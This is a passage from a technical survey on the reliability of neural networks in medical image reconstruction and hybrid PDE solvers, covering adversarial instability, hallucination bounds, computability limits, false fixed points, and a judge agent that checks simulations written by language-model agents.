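Antun, Renna and colleagues started the debate with *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019, published in a journal in 2020). They tested six published networks in three ways. First, they searched for the tiny change to the image or the measurements that would alter the network's output most. Second, they added a small but clearly visible detail, such as a playing-card symbol or the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether it appeared in the reconstruction. Third, they gave the networks more measurements than in training, which ought to improve the result.

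| Network | Scanner | Tiny perturbation | Small added detail | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI | severe damage | kept | not possible |
| Deep MRI | MRI | severe damage | kept | better |
| MRI-VN | MRI | severe damage | partly kept | no improvement |
| Med 50 | CT | moderate damage | not reported | worse |
| DAGAN | MRI | not reported | badly blurred | worse |
| Ell 50 | CT | not reported | lost | worse |

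With Deep MRI, the smallest perturbation was invisible, yet the reconstruction contained false structures that a doctor could not easily dismiss. Larger perturbations were less dangerous because they produced images so distorted that anyone would reject them. Ell 50, which was trained only on images of ellipses, failed in the opposite way by erasing every symbol and letter.

Antun and colleagues ran a classical sparse method on the same perturbed data, and it was hardly affected. They concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods" for problems that other methods can solve stably. However, they had searched for perturbations that would harm the networks, so the classical method's performance on those perturbations is only weak evidence of its stability.

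Classical sparse methods have a theoretical guarantee that, under suitable assumptions, their error is at most a constant times the noise. But this guarantee is weak if the constant is large. If the constant were 100, for example, the guarantee would still allow noise of 1% to ruin the image.

### The same attack on classical methods

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, attacked both kinds of method in the same way. For a given image $x_0$ and a reconstruction method $R$, they searched for the noise that does the most harm within a fixed budget $\eta$:

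$$\max_{e}\ \|R(Ax_0+e)-x_0\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|e\|_2\le\eta.$$

This search follows the gradient of the error with respect to the noise, which is easy to compute for a network. Total-variation minimisation has no explicit formula to differentiate, so Genzel and colleagues wrote out the steps of an iterative solver as one long formula and differentiated the formula.

They trained more than 25 networks, which took over two years of GPU time. The tasks ranged from reconstructing artificial signals of 256 numbers from 100 random measurements to reconstructing real knee MRI scans of 102,400 pixels from 17,178 measurements. They tuned the classical method, total-variation minimisation, to each noise level, which gave it an advantage. In every scenario, at least some of the networks were as robust as the classical method under the worst noise the researchers could find. Under ordinary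 random noise at medium to high levels, the networks were more accurate. Artificial signals with a few sharp jumps suit the classical method perfectly, and it recovered them exactly from noiseless data, while the networks did not.

The two kinds of method failed differently under attack. Total-variation minimisation lost resolution and produced staircase patterns and isolated dots. The networks' images stayed sharp, but at the highest noise level they contained ellipses that did not exist. When Genzel and colleagues gave the same attacked measurements to total-variation minimisation, the same false ellipses appeared. The attack had put them into the measurements, so the networks' reconstructions were correct for the data they received. Perturbations designed against the classical method did not harm the networks much.

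Genzel and colleagues suggest that Antun and colleagues found so much worse behaviour because the networks they tested had learned from noiseless data. In one of Genzel and colleagues' own experiments, a network trained without noise broke down when the worst-case noise reached about 15%, whereas the same design trained with random noise did not. Noiseless training cannot be the full explanation, because AUTOMAP's training data contained noise and a tiny perturbation still ruined its output.

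A second test came from Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*. They used 10 knee scans with a quarter of the usual measurements and compared four methods:

- U-net, a common and simple trained network;
- VarNet, then the most accurate trained network on this type of data;
- a classical method that looks for images with few non-zero wavelet coefficients, of the kind many clinics use;
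- ConvDecoder, an untrained network that they fit to each scan separately.

They designed a perturbation against each of the four methods and applied it to all four. Each method was vulnerable to the perturbation designed for it. Perturbations aimed at U-net had a fairly mild effect on the classical method, as Antun and colleagues had found for other networks. Perturbations aimed at the classical method damaged it significantly but had only a mild effect on U-net.

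Neither study shows which kind of method is more robust. The search for the worst noise can get stuck before finding it, so a method may look robust because the attack on it was poor. This problem may favour classical methods in the experiments by Genzel and colleagues, who had to cut the number of solver iterations to make the attack feasible. Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the four methods because of this problem, although VarNet did slightly worse than the others.

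Nobody attacks an MRI scanner in this way, so unusual patients and unfamiliar equipment are the more practical concern. Darestani and colleagues tuned each method on one collection of knee scans and tested it on another. They also tuned the methods on brain scans and tested them on knee scans. All the methods lost a similar amount of accuracy. The classical method lost accuracy because its penalty strength had been chosen to suit the first collection. The method that was most accurate on familiar data was usually the most accurate on unfamiliar data too. The networks also recovered small signs of disease better than the classical method.

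These results fit the four-pixel example, where total-variation minimisation never invents a bright pixel but blurs a real one beyond recognition. A doctor looking for small lesions could hardly rely on that method.

### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

Experiments can only test the networks that people have trained. The last problem on Steve Smale's list for the 21st century is a broader question, which *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) quotes as "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" Colbrook and colleagues prove a theorem about a narrow but precise part of it, which is whether an algorithm can train a network to solve basis pursuit, the Lasso or a close variant.

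The training data in the theorem are a matrix $A$ and a finite list of measurement vectors. The algorithm may read their entries to any finite accuracy. For any such data, a network exists that returns a minimiser for every vector on the list, because a large enough network can pass through any finite set of points.

Even when an accurate network exists, training may be unable to find it. For every whole number $K>2$, Colbrook and colleagues construct a class of well-conditioned problems for which no training algorithm can produce a network with $K$ correct digits on every problem, and a randomized one cannot do so with probability above 1/2. As in the extended Smale problem, the task gets easier when fewer digits are required. $K-1$ digits are possible but may require an arbitrarily large amount of training data, while $K-2$ digits need very little.

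Colbrook's lecture slides, *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, give a numerical example of the barrier. It uses a matrix with 19 rows and 20 columns, derived from a cosine transform, and 8,000 training vectors. One network, LISTA, is a trained version of a classical iterative method. The other, FIRENET, is a classical optimisation algorithm whose steps its designers wrote out as network layers.

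| $K$ | Error allowed | Error of LISTA | Error of FIRENET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

Each row covers a different class of problems. Both networks miss the required accuracy on all three classes, and giving them inputs accurate to 30 binary digits instead of 10 does not help.

This theorem applies to classical solvers as well as learned methods, so it does not show that learned methods are less reliable. It rules out any program that takes approximate data and always returns a minimiser to $K$ digits for such problems. Training a network and then running it is also a program that takes approximate data and returns a vector, so it cannot always reach that accuracy either. FIRENET, which is essentially a classical algorithm written as a network, fails along with LISTA. The theorem does refute a common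 argument for trusting networks, which is that an accurate and stable network must be attainable because approximation theory proves that one exists.

The theorem also concerns networks that imitate a classical optimisation problem. A hospital instead uses a network to produce an image that closely matches the patient, and two or three correct digits are usually enough. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) finds that when there is a lot of noise, networks can be very robust relative to it, even though high accuracy is often unattainable.

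A guarantee becomes possible if the matrix has a version of the robust nullspace property, the condition that prevents two sparse images from producing nearly the same measurements. Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that builds a FIRENET for any such matrix. If $\delta$ bounds both the noise and the image's distance from the nearest sparse one, then a network with a number of layers proportional to $n$ has an error of at most a constant times

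$$\delta+e^{-n}.$$

With enough layers, only the first term matters. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* also proves that random sampling patterns for MRI satisfy the condition with high probability if the scanner takes enough measurements. The guarantee depends on the same assumption about the images that classical sparse methods make. If the patient's image is far from sparse, $\delta$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

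One theorem applies specifically to neural networks. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) considers classification, such as deciding whether a picture shows a cat, by networks of standard ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. For many simple classification problems, if the designer fixes the number of layers and units in advance, every training procedure produces a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist for the same problems.

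The one-dimensional case shows why a fixed size is a handicap. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces, and its size limits the number of pieces. The label it assigns can therefore change only a limited number of times along a line, even if the correct label changes more often. This explains only part of the theorem, but it suggests that designers should let a network's size depend on the problem. The theorem does not apply directly to image reconstruction, where the correct output need not jump from one class to another.

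### Would an analogue computer help?

Most of these limits arise because a digital computer works with finite approximations of real numbers. In *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) ask whether a different kind of machine could do better. They compare the Turing machine, the standard model of a digital computer, with the Blum–Shub–Smale machine, which stores real numbers exactly and can add, multiply and compare them in single steps. They use the Blum–Shub–Smale machine as an idealised model of analogue computing, in which physical quantities such as voltages represent numbers.

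In the linear program with two corners, for example, a Blum–Shub–Smale machine can compare $d$ with zero in one step and return the right corner. Drawing on earlier proofs, Boche and colleagues conclude that, under fairly general conditions, correct solvers could exist on such machines for inverse problems, the class that includes image reconstruction. The same guarantee is not possible on Turing machines. Boche and colleagues see this as a reason to develop analogue hardware, in addition to its possible energy savings.

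The theorem by Colbrook and colleagues also covers Blum–Shub–Smale machines, but it does not contradict this result, because it assumes a different input. In the earlier result the machine already holds the exact number, whereas in the theorem it receives only approximations, and perfect arithmetic cannot recover the missing digits.

Real analogue hardware resembles the second case. A circuit that represents $d$ as a voltage is noisy, so it cannot detect the sign of $d$ when $d$ is smaller than the noise. The scanner's own noise would limit even a perfect circuit. Boche and colleagues accept that analogue computing has no agreed mathematical model and that a realistic one would need to include errors and error correction. Until someone builds hardware that avoids these problems, the argument is about idealised machines and gives hospitals no reason to expect better scans from an analogue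 computer.

In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) consider the opposite remedy of dropping real numbers altogether. They prove that, with real numbers, some problems cannot be solved by any program, and others have a computable solver that no algorithm can find from data. For example, no learning algorithm can recover every real-valued network exactly from samples of its output. These obstacles disappear if the data and the network's weights can only take values on a fixed grid, such as numbers with four decimals.

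The difficulty then lies in rounding real numbers to the grid. If a program rounds to whole numbers and the true value is exactly 0.5, approximations such as 0.4999 and 0.5001 never determine which side of the boundary it is on. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues prove that no program can do this rounding correctly for every real number. A solver can therefore be provably correct on the rounded problem, but nobody can guarantee that the problem was rounded correctly. This limitation is acceptable for measurements that are already uncertain in the third digit.

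### When a false detail is unavoidable

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, May 2026) approaches the question through the measurements. It starts with a set of realistic images, such as all plausible brain scans. For given measurements $y$, the feasible set $F_y$ contains every realistic image that could have produced $y$ with noise smaller than $\epsilon$. The diameter of $F_y$ is the largest distance between two images in it.

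The diameter gives a lower limit on the error of every method. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two feasible images and let $z$ be whatever the method returns. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|x-x'\|\le\|x-z\|+\|z-x'\|,$$

so $z$ is at least half of $\|x-x'\|$ away from one of them, and that one may be the truth. For the worst patient, the error is therefore at least half the diameter (or arbitrarily close to it). The argument does not mention how the method works. Iagaru and colleagues state that the limit holds equally for total-variation methods, Bayesian methods and modern image generators.

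A method hallucinates a detail, in their sense, if it returns a realistic image that contains the detail when the true image does not, so a large error alone is not enough. They prove the following for methods whose output is always realistic and always agrees with the measurements to within the noise.

- Any hallucinated detail is almost invisible to the scanner: it changes the noiseless measurements by at most $2\epsilon$. Both images have to explain the same $y$, so their noiseless measurements each lie within $\epsilon$ of it.
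- No hallucinated detail is larger than the largest diameter of any feasible set.
- A method that returns a single image hallucinates whenever the feasible set contains more than one image. For any size below half the diameter, there is a possible true image on which it inserts a false detail of at least that size.

The last point follows from the definitions. The method's output $z$ is realistic and fits the measurements, so it is also in the feasible set. Some other image $x$ in the set is at least about half the set's diameter away from $z$. If $x$ is the true image, everything in $z$ that is not in $x$ is a hallucination.

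They also give an exact condition for when a method inserts a false detail into an image. Given two images, one with the detail and one without, the method inserts the detail into the second if and only if it is too accurate on the first, meaning that it still reconstructs the first image when noise has made that image's measurements look like those of the second. One can test this condition without knowing the true image.

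The error limit applies to classical methods too, but the statement about hallucination depends on the output being realistic. Suppose that only the four-pixel images with a single bright pixel are realistic. If the measurements are again 2 and 0, the feasible set is $\{(2,0,0,0),\,(0,2,0,0)\}$ and its diameter is 2.8. Total-variation minimisation returns $(1,1,0,0)$, which is 1.4 from both. This is the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve, and since the image is not realistic, it does not count as a hallucination. A method that always returns a realistic image has to pick one of the two, so it is either exactly right or wrong by 2.8. Any method required to return realistic images has this larger worst-case error, but the problem affects modern networks more often because their designers train them to produce such images.

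To estimate the limit for a given scan, Iagaru and colleagues search a collection of images for those that fit the measurements and take the two that are furthest apart. Half the distance between them is a lower limit on the worst-case error. Adding images to the collection can raise this estimate but never lower it, and under mild assumptions the estimate converges to the true value as the collection grows.

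The first test used handwritten digits. Networks were trained to enlarge blurred images of 12 by 12 pixels to the original 28 by 28, using training data that left out the digits 1, 3 and 4. The network trained without noise did not hallucinate on the first 100 test images. Without noise, no two digits in the collection have the same blurred image, so the estimated diameter is zero. Networks trained with noise did hallucinate, and did so more at the higher noise level. The lower level was about as large as the difference between the most similar blurred digits, which is the point at which noise can turn one digit into another.

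Training a network with random noise can protect it from sudden breakdowns, as Genzel and colleagues found, but it does not protect it from hallucinating. A network that ignores small differences in the measurements must give the same answer for two images whose measurements differ only slightly, even if the images themselves are very different. Non-robustness and hallucination are separate faults, and reducing one can increase the other.

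The automatic search failed for MRI. Among more than 16,500 brain slices, taken with an eighth of the usual measurements, no two were similar enough for noise to explain the difference. Iagaru and colleagues therefore made their own pairs. They took a detail from one scan, removed the part that the scanner measures, and pasted the rest into another scan. A pineal cyst still looked like a cyst after this, but it was missing from the image that a U-net reconstructed from the new scan's measurements. A tumour-like mass changed so much that it was doubtful whether it still looked realistic, which means that the scanner measures a good part of such a mass.

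The pasted cyst shows that a realistic cyst can be invisible to the scanner, but not that real cysts usually are. Most would leave some trace, which was deliberately removed in this experiment. Another test replaced the brain's central ventricle in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 most suitable pairs. For each pair, the larger of the network's two errors was usually above the theoretical lower limit but of the same order of magnitude. The limit is therefore informative, although its usefulness depends on the pairs that people can find or make.

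### Errors that look right

For a patient, the size of an error matters less than whether a doctor notices it. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, defines a hallucination as a plausible error. It calls a hallucination impactful if it makes the device worse at its medical task, and benign otherwise. Whether an error is plausible depends on who is looking, and a benign hallucination can become impactful if someone later uses the image for another decision.

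Two CT images illustrate the difference between hallucinations and other consequential errors. In the first, a scan from a limited range of angles has left streaks across the picture. Any radiologist recognises these and knows their cause. In the second, which contains the hallucination, a network has enlarged an image with a quarter of the original resolution and added two loops of bowel and some spots that look like plaque. These additions become obvious only next to the complete scan, which in practice nobody would have.

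Granstedt and colleagues conclude that a learned method could lead to worse outcomes even if it makes fewer harmful errors, because doctors catch a smaller share of them. Radiologists also know how classical methods fail and can, for example, switch off smoothing if they suspect it has hidden a lesion. Their argument is plausible, but they support it with a schematic diagram rather than patient data. It also fits some classical errors badly, because total-variation minimisation can smooth away a small lesion and leave tissue that looks healthy, with no streaks to warn the radiologist.

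There is good evidence that plausible errors occur without any attack. Colbrook's slides reproduce a page from the report on the 2020 fastMRI challenge, in which teams competed to reconstruct brain scans from few measurements. One entry added a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because of surgical staples. Others made an abnormality look like normal anatomy. The three examples scored between 0.938 and 0.964 on a standard measure of similarity to the true image, where 1 is perfect, so the errors were hard to detect from the scores.

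Iagaru and colleagues also quote a clinical study of faster scans processed with Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial deep-learning method. Image quality was the same as or better than that of standard scans in 95.7% of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8% of them contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. Some of these artefacts could have been mistaken for disease. The accelerated scans used fewer measurements than the standard ones, so the study cannot separate the effect of the network from that of the missing data. A classical method would also have done worse with fewer measurements, though its errors might have been easier to recognise.

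## Solvers that combine learned and classical steps

In image reconstruction, the network's output is usually the final result, and often nobody can check it without a complete scan. In a hybrid solver, which combines learned and classical steps, a classical algorithm can correct or reject the network's output before the user sees it. How much protection this gives depends on what the network is allowed to change.

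### Where the network enters

Researchers have built many hybrid solvers for partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature or stress vary over space and time. A classical solver replaces the unknown function with its values at grid points. If the equation is linear, this gives a large linear system $Au=f$. The solver then improves an approximate solution $u$ step by step until the residual $f-Au$ is small enough.

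| What the network may change | Example | What a small residual still proves |
|---|---|---|
| The starting point or search order | A first guess for Newton's method | The answer satisfies the user's equations to within the tolerance |
| The update within an iteration | A learned correction between classical steps | The same, if the solver computes the residual from the user's equations |
| The equation being solved | A learned formula for turbulence too fine for the grid | Only that the answer satisfies the learned equation |

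A poor starting point can waste time or make the solver fail, but it cannot make the stopping test accept an answer it would otherwise reject. However, the test may accept several answers, and the starting point can then determine which one the user gets. In the two-corner linear program, for example, a simplex solver that starts at the wrong corner can stop there at once when $d$ is tiny. Similarly, the equation $x^3-x=0$ has solutions $-1$, 0 and 1. Newton's method finds 0 if it starts at 0.1 and 1 if it starts at 0.9, and the residual is zero at both.

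Similarly, a network may choose which branch an integer-programming solver explores next. The answer stays correct as long as the solver discards a branch only when a valid bound rules it out.

Using a network to change the update is riskier. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nodal Hybrid Neural Solvers for Parametric PDE Systems* that a hybrid usually keeps the classical algorithm's convergence theory if the network only sets one of the algorithm's parameters, such as a weight. A network that computes the correction itself needs a new convergence theory. The stopping test can still keep the solver from accepting a bad answer, but only if it measures the residual.

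If the network changes the equation, a small residual no longer shows that the answer is accurate. For smooth flow through a channel, the speed is inversely proportional to the viscosity. If a network sets the viscosity 10% too low, the computed speed is 11% too high, even if the solver reduces the residual to zero. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for evidence from outside the learned equation, such as conservation of physical quantities, stability over long runs and comparison with a finer classical calculation.

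### How HINTS divides the work

*A Hybrid Iterative Numerical Transferable Solver (HINTS) for PDEs* (2022) introduced a scheme that alternates a classical smoother with DeepONet, a type of neural operator. A smoother is a cheap iteration such as Jacobi's method, which adjusts the value at each grid point to fit its neighbours. One cycle of HINTS applies the smoother $n$ times and the network once:

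$$u\leftarrow u+\omega S(f-Au)\quad(n\text{ times}),\qquad\text{then}\qquad u\leftarrow u+N(f-Au).$$

Here $S$ is a simple approximation to the inverse of $A$, $\omega$ is a step size, and $N$ is the network. The network receives the residual and returns an estimate of the error. If $e$ is the true error, the residual equals $Ae$, so the error changes over one cycle as follows:

$$\tilde e=(I-\omega SA)^n\,e^{(k)},\qquad e^{(k+1)}=\tilde e-N(A\tilde e).$$

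A perfect network would return $\tilde e$ itself, and the solver would finish after one cycle.

A real network is imperfect, and the scheme relies on its learned and classical parts having different weaknesses. For the equation $-u''=f$ on an interval with 801 grid points, any error is a sum of sine waves, from a single arch across the interval to waves that change sign at every grid point. *A hybrid iterative method based on MIONet for PDEs* (Hu and Jin, 2024) shows that each step of a common smoother multiplies the wave with $i$ arches by $\cos^2(\pi i h/2)$, where $h$ is the grid spacing, here 1/800.

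| Arches in the wave | Share left after 1 step | Share left after 19 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999996 | 0.99993 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.000002 |

The smoother removes fine waves almost at once, but it would need about 180,000 steps to halve the broadest one. Networks have the opposite bias, because training usually fits broad patterns before fine ones. If the network removes 90% of the broadest wave in each cycle, six cycles reduce it to a millionth of its original size. The next round of smoothing removes any fine waves the network adds by mistake.

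The solver is weakest on waves of intermediate frequency, such as the one with 20 arches. The smoother removes only 3% of that wave in a cycle of 19 steps. If the network leaves the wave unchanged, reducing it to a millionth of its original size takes about 470 cycles. If the network enlarges it by more than 3% per cycle, the wave grows.

Hu and Jin prove when such a scheme converges. They assume that the network is linear in the residual, so that doubling the residual doubles the correction and the correction for a sum of two residuals is the sum of their corrections. Each cycle then multiplies the error by a fixed matrix. The error shrinks to zero from every starting point if and only if

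$$\rho\big((I-NA)\,(I-\omega SA)^n\big)<1,$$

where $\rho$ is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues.

If the smoother converges on its own, the condition holds for large enough $n$, however bad the network is, but the required $n$ can be impractically large. For example, if the network doubled the broadest wave, it would take about 180,000 smoothing steps after each correction just to undo the doubling.

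The theorem does not cover the DeepONet in HINTS, because that network, unlike the one Hu and Jin build, is not linear in the residual. A nonlinear network can correct a large residual well and a small one badly, or return a non-zero correction when the residual is zero. The solver then cannot settle on the exact solution, because the network would move it away again. Rayan, Patel and Tewari (2025), in *A Greedy PDE Router for Blending Neural Operators and Classical Methods*, point out that designers can prevent this non-zero correction by leaving out the network's bias terms, the constants it adds regardless of its input.

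They also criticise the fixed schedule in HINTS, because a badly timed network step can increase the error. They train a second model to choose the next step based on the current state. They train it on problems with known solutions, because the true error is unknown when the solver runs. Their method solved three types of equation faster than HINTS. A wrong choice can waste time, but a residual test still prevents the solver from accepting a poor answer.

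### False fixed points

Wu, van Beek and colleagues (2026), in *Are Deep Learning Based Hybrid PDE Solvers Reliable?*, found that HINTS can stop improving long before it reaches the solution. They trained its network on grids of 31 points and then solved a one-dimensional diffusion problem with 801 points, using 19 smoothing steps per network step. The change in $u$ over a full cycle fell to about $10^{-4}$ and stayed there, while the residual stayed near 10. They call this a false fixed point because the iteration has almost stopped changing $u$ although the equations are far from satisfied.

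A residual of 10 is large here. The source term $f$ has a typical size of 1 at each point, so even the guess $u=0$ has a residual of only about $\sqrt{801}\approx28$.

The error can still be large when the update is this small. In the usual finite-difference form, the diagonal entries of $A$ are about $2\times800^2$, or 1.3 million, and Jacobi's method divides the residual by them. A residual of 10 therefore changes $u$ by about $8\times10^{-6}$ per step, or about $1.5\times10^{-4}$ over 19 steps. Wu and colleagues measured roughly this update, so the smoother was probably still moving slowly toward the solution while the network contributed almost nothing. To a user, such slow convergence looks much the same as a true fixed point.

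A solver that stops when the update falls below $10^{-3}$ would report success here. The gam function and MATLAB's lasso routine stopped too early for much the same reason, so the mistake long predates neural operators. The HINTS cycle already computes the residual as input to the network, so testing the residual instead of the update would add almost no computation.

Some changes in training helped. The original loss function compares the network's output with a known solution. Wu and colleagues replaced it with the relative residual,

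$$\frac{\|f-A\,N(f)\|^2}{\|f\|^2},$$

which needs no known solutions and gives more weight to fine waves. HINTS then reached smaller residuals on both diffusion problems and Helmholtz problems, which describe waves of a single frequency. The same change made another hybrid, the Fourier neural solver, perform much worse or even diverge, so it is not a general remedy.

Another weakness is that the network is trained only on the first residual of each problem, although it later has to correct residuals left after many cycles. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained the network inside ten complete cycles. For HINTS, this training took 10.9 times as long and reduced the number of cycles needed by only about 15%.

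A change in the update rule helped much more. Anderson acceleration, a classical technique, combines recent approximations with weights that add up to 1. Its usual form chooses the weights that make the combined update as small as possible. This barely helped HINTS, because near a false fixed point the updates are already small. Wu and colleagues instead chose the weights that minimise the residual. This works even with a nonlinear network, because the equations themselves are linear:

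$$f-A\sum_j\alpha_jg_j=\sum_j\alpha_j\,(f-Ag_j)\qquad\text{if }\sum_j\alpha_j=1.$$

For example, if two successive approximations leave residuals of 0.9 and 0.8 in the same direction, nine times the later approximation minus eight times the earlier one has a residual of zero. The new approximation never has a larger residual than the best of those it combines.

On a Helmholtz problem with 801 points, the usual form of the acceleration stalled near $10^{-2}$, while the version that minimises the residual reached $10^{-10}$. These test problems are small, and Gaussian elimination solves a one-dimensional system of this size in a few thousand operations. The experiments therefore help to explain the failure but do not show that HINTS is useful at this scale.

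### Starting Newton's method from a prediction

Many engineering equations are nonlinear. Newton's method solves such an equation, $r(u)=0$, by repeatedly replacing it with a linear one. Each step solves $J\,\delta=-r(u)$, where the Jacobian $J$ contains the derivatives of $r$, and then adds $\delta$, or a fraction of it, to $u$. The method converges very quickly near a solution but can fail far from one. Engineers therefore often apply a large load in small increments and solve the equations at each stage. A network that predicts the final state could let them skip the stages.

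*Spectrally Safe Neural Operator Warm-Starts for Large-Scale Newton Solvers* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that an accurate prediction can still be a bad starting point for Newton's method. The paper studies a rubber-like block that hardly changes volume when stretched. A network trained on 300 solutions of a two-dimensional version reached a relative error of about 0.003. For a displacement of 1, which doubles the block's height, the predicted shape looked almost identical to the true one. Yet the Jacobian at the prediction had nine negative eigenvalues, when all should have been positive.

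Conjugate gradients, a standard method for very large linear systems, requires a matrix with positive eigenvalues. For a matrix $J$ and initial residual $r$, its first step has length $r\cdot r/(r\cdot Jr)$. If $J$ has eigenvalues 1 and $-1$, and $r$ has equal components along the two eigenvectors, the denominator is zero and the method breaks down. Direct elimination does not require positive eigenvalues, but it needs too much memory for the largest problems.

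The error arose because the network's training loss was the average error in position, while changes in volume depend on how quickly the displacement varies from point to point. An error of 0.001 that oscillates over a distance of 0.01 changes the slope by up to 0.6. Some parts of the block shrank to 40% of their original volume in the prediction, but none shrinks below about 80% in the true solution. The material resists volume changes 49 times as strongly as shear, so small defects can have a large effect on the Jacobian.

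Oh and colleagues corrected the network with a short second round of training that penalised changes in volume. This training used 30 displacements, needed no new solutions and took less than a minute on one processor. All the eigenvalues became positive. With the original predictions, Newton's method with conjugate gradients had failed at all seven displacements tested. With direct elimination it had succeeded at only two, so the linear solver was not the only problem. After the correction, Newton's method with conjugate gradients succeeded at six of the seven.

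They then tested a three-dimensional block with about 800,000 unknowns at ten displacements, with a network whose average error was about 0.001.

| Starting point | Displacements solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Original prediction | 2 |
| Original prediction, smoothed by a classical method | 5 |
| Prediction after the second round of training | 9 |
| Prediction after the second round of training, smoothed | 10 |

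For a block with 6.4 million unknowns, conjugate gradients stalled again. Oh and colleagues switched to a linear solver that tolerates negative eigenvalues and loosened its accuracy requirement in the early steps. The hybrid then took 133 seconds for a displacement of 1, compared with 538 for the classical method with small increments, a speedup of 4.05. For a displacement of 2, it took 200 seconds compared with 1,074, a speedup of 5.38.

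The unsuccessful runs diverged or stalled, so the residual stayed large and gave no false sign of success, which is how a hybrid should fail. The same study shows that using the network in every step, rather than only at the start, can undo the solver's progress. In a test with two unknowns and a poorly trained network, each Newton step reduced the residual to about $10^{-8}$, and the next network step raised it above $10^{-4}$ again. But in a fluid-flow test, using another poorly trained network in every step led to success in some runs that had failed when it supplied only the starting point.

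### Whether the hybrids are worth the risk

A hybrid that passes a residual test can be as accurate as a classical solver, so its main advantage must be speed. The evidence for faster solutions is weaker than the number of papers reporting them suggests. Huang and colleagues cite an audit by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on equations related to fluid flow. In 60 of them (79%), the baseline was weak, meaning roughly that a better classical method was available or the methods were not compared at equal accuracy.

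The audit covers machine learning for fluid equations in general, gives no separate figure for hybrids, and concerns speed rather than correctness. But users have no reason to accept the new ways a hybrid can fail if it is no faster than the best classical solver.

The obvious competitor to HINTS is multigrid, a classical method that removes broad waves of error on coarser grids, where they span fewer grid points and a smoother can reduce them. Huang and colleagues report that a multigrid version of HINTS, used to speed up another iterative solver, beat a widely used multigrid program on Helmholtz problems with over a million unknowns. However, that program ran with its default settings, and multigrid tends to struggle with Helmholtz equations, so a specialised classical solver would be a tougher test.

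The cost of training also matters. Measure all costs in classical solves. Let $\gamma$ be the cost of one training solution, $N_{\mathrm{tr}}$ the number of training solutions, $\tau$ the cost of training and $S$ the speedup. Huang and colleagues give the number of problems after which the learned method saves time overall:

$$N^*=\frac{\gamma N_{\mathrm{tr}}+\tau}{1-1/S}.$$

In one well-known application, a neural operator solved each problem 440 times as fast as the classical solver. Including data generation and training, it took about 12 hours to solve 30,000 problems, compared with 18 hours for the classical solver, so it was only 1.5 times as fast overall.

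The formula also applies to the Newton hybrid for the rubber block. Generating its training data took 4.2 hours on 64 processor cores, and the main training took 42.4 hours on one graphics processor. If we count an hour on the graphics processor as an hour on 128 cores, the hybrid must solve about 180 problems with a displacement of 2, or about 400 with a displacement of 1, to save as much computing as this preparation used. These problems differ only in the displacement, so interpolating between the 100 stored training solutions might give a good starting point without any network. It would also be a stronger baseline than starting from nothing.

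Huang and colleagues consider the evidence weakest for learned iterative solvers such as HINTS, partly because researchers have not studied their failures enough. They find it strongest for hybrids that learn a correction to the equation or its discrete form, even though a small residual proves least for these hybrids. Such hybrids keep most of a stable classical method, and their failures often show up as lost mass, lost energy or instability. Some have also matched finer classical calculations with less computation, for example on two-dimensional turbulence.

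### Agents that write the simulation

A language-model agent may choose the equations and write both the solver and the code that computes the residual. If it misinterprets the task, it may print a tiny residual for the wrong problem.

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) tested a system with three agents. The first turns a request in ordinary language into a specification that lists the region, equations, boundary and initial conditions, desired outputs and tolerance. The second writes and runs the solver. The third, the judge, checks their work with classical mathematics. Before the run, it checks the units, the boundary conditions, whether the problem has a unique and stable solution, whether the chosen method converges, and how much computation the run will need. Afterwards, it checks the residual, conservation laws, symmetries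 and physical limits.

The 134 test cases consisted of 12 problems used to develop the judge, 72 tasks from outside scientists and 50 inputs designed to cause failures.

| Checks by the judge | Wrong answers without warning |
|---|---|
| None | 56 (42%) |
| Before the run only | 8 (6%) |
| Before and after the run | 2 (1.5%) |

The 72 tasks are the best evidence, because 12 scientists chose them from their own research and a coordinator outside Yang's company collected them before the system ran any of them. The system solved 64 (89%), compared with 53% without the judge. Of the other eight, the judge correctly rejected three as having no well-defined solution and rejected two because the request was ambiguous. Two ran out of memory, and one produced a wrong answer.

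The judge can prevent errors like one in a CT reconstruction, where code written without it assumed that the scanner had covered 360 degrees instead of 180. The picture had doubled edges and streaks. However far a solver reduced the residual of that faulty model, the picture would not improve much.

The two remaining failures occurred near bifurcations, where the number or type of solutions changes. For example, once the load on a straight column passes a critical value, the column can buckle to either side or, in theory, stay straight, and all three shapes satisfy the equations. Negative eigenvalues of the Jacobian would show that the straight shape is unstable, but not which way a real column will bend. That depends on tiny imperfections, much as the minimiser of the two-corner linear program depends on the sign of a tiny $d$. Yang proposed several ways to detect bifurcations, including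 repeating the calculation with slightly different data, but had not yet tried them.

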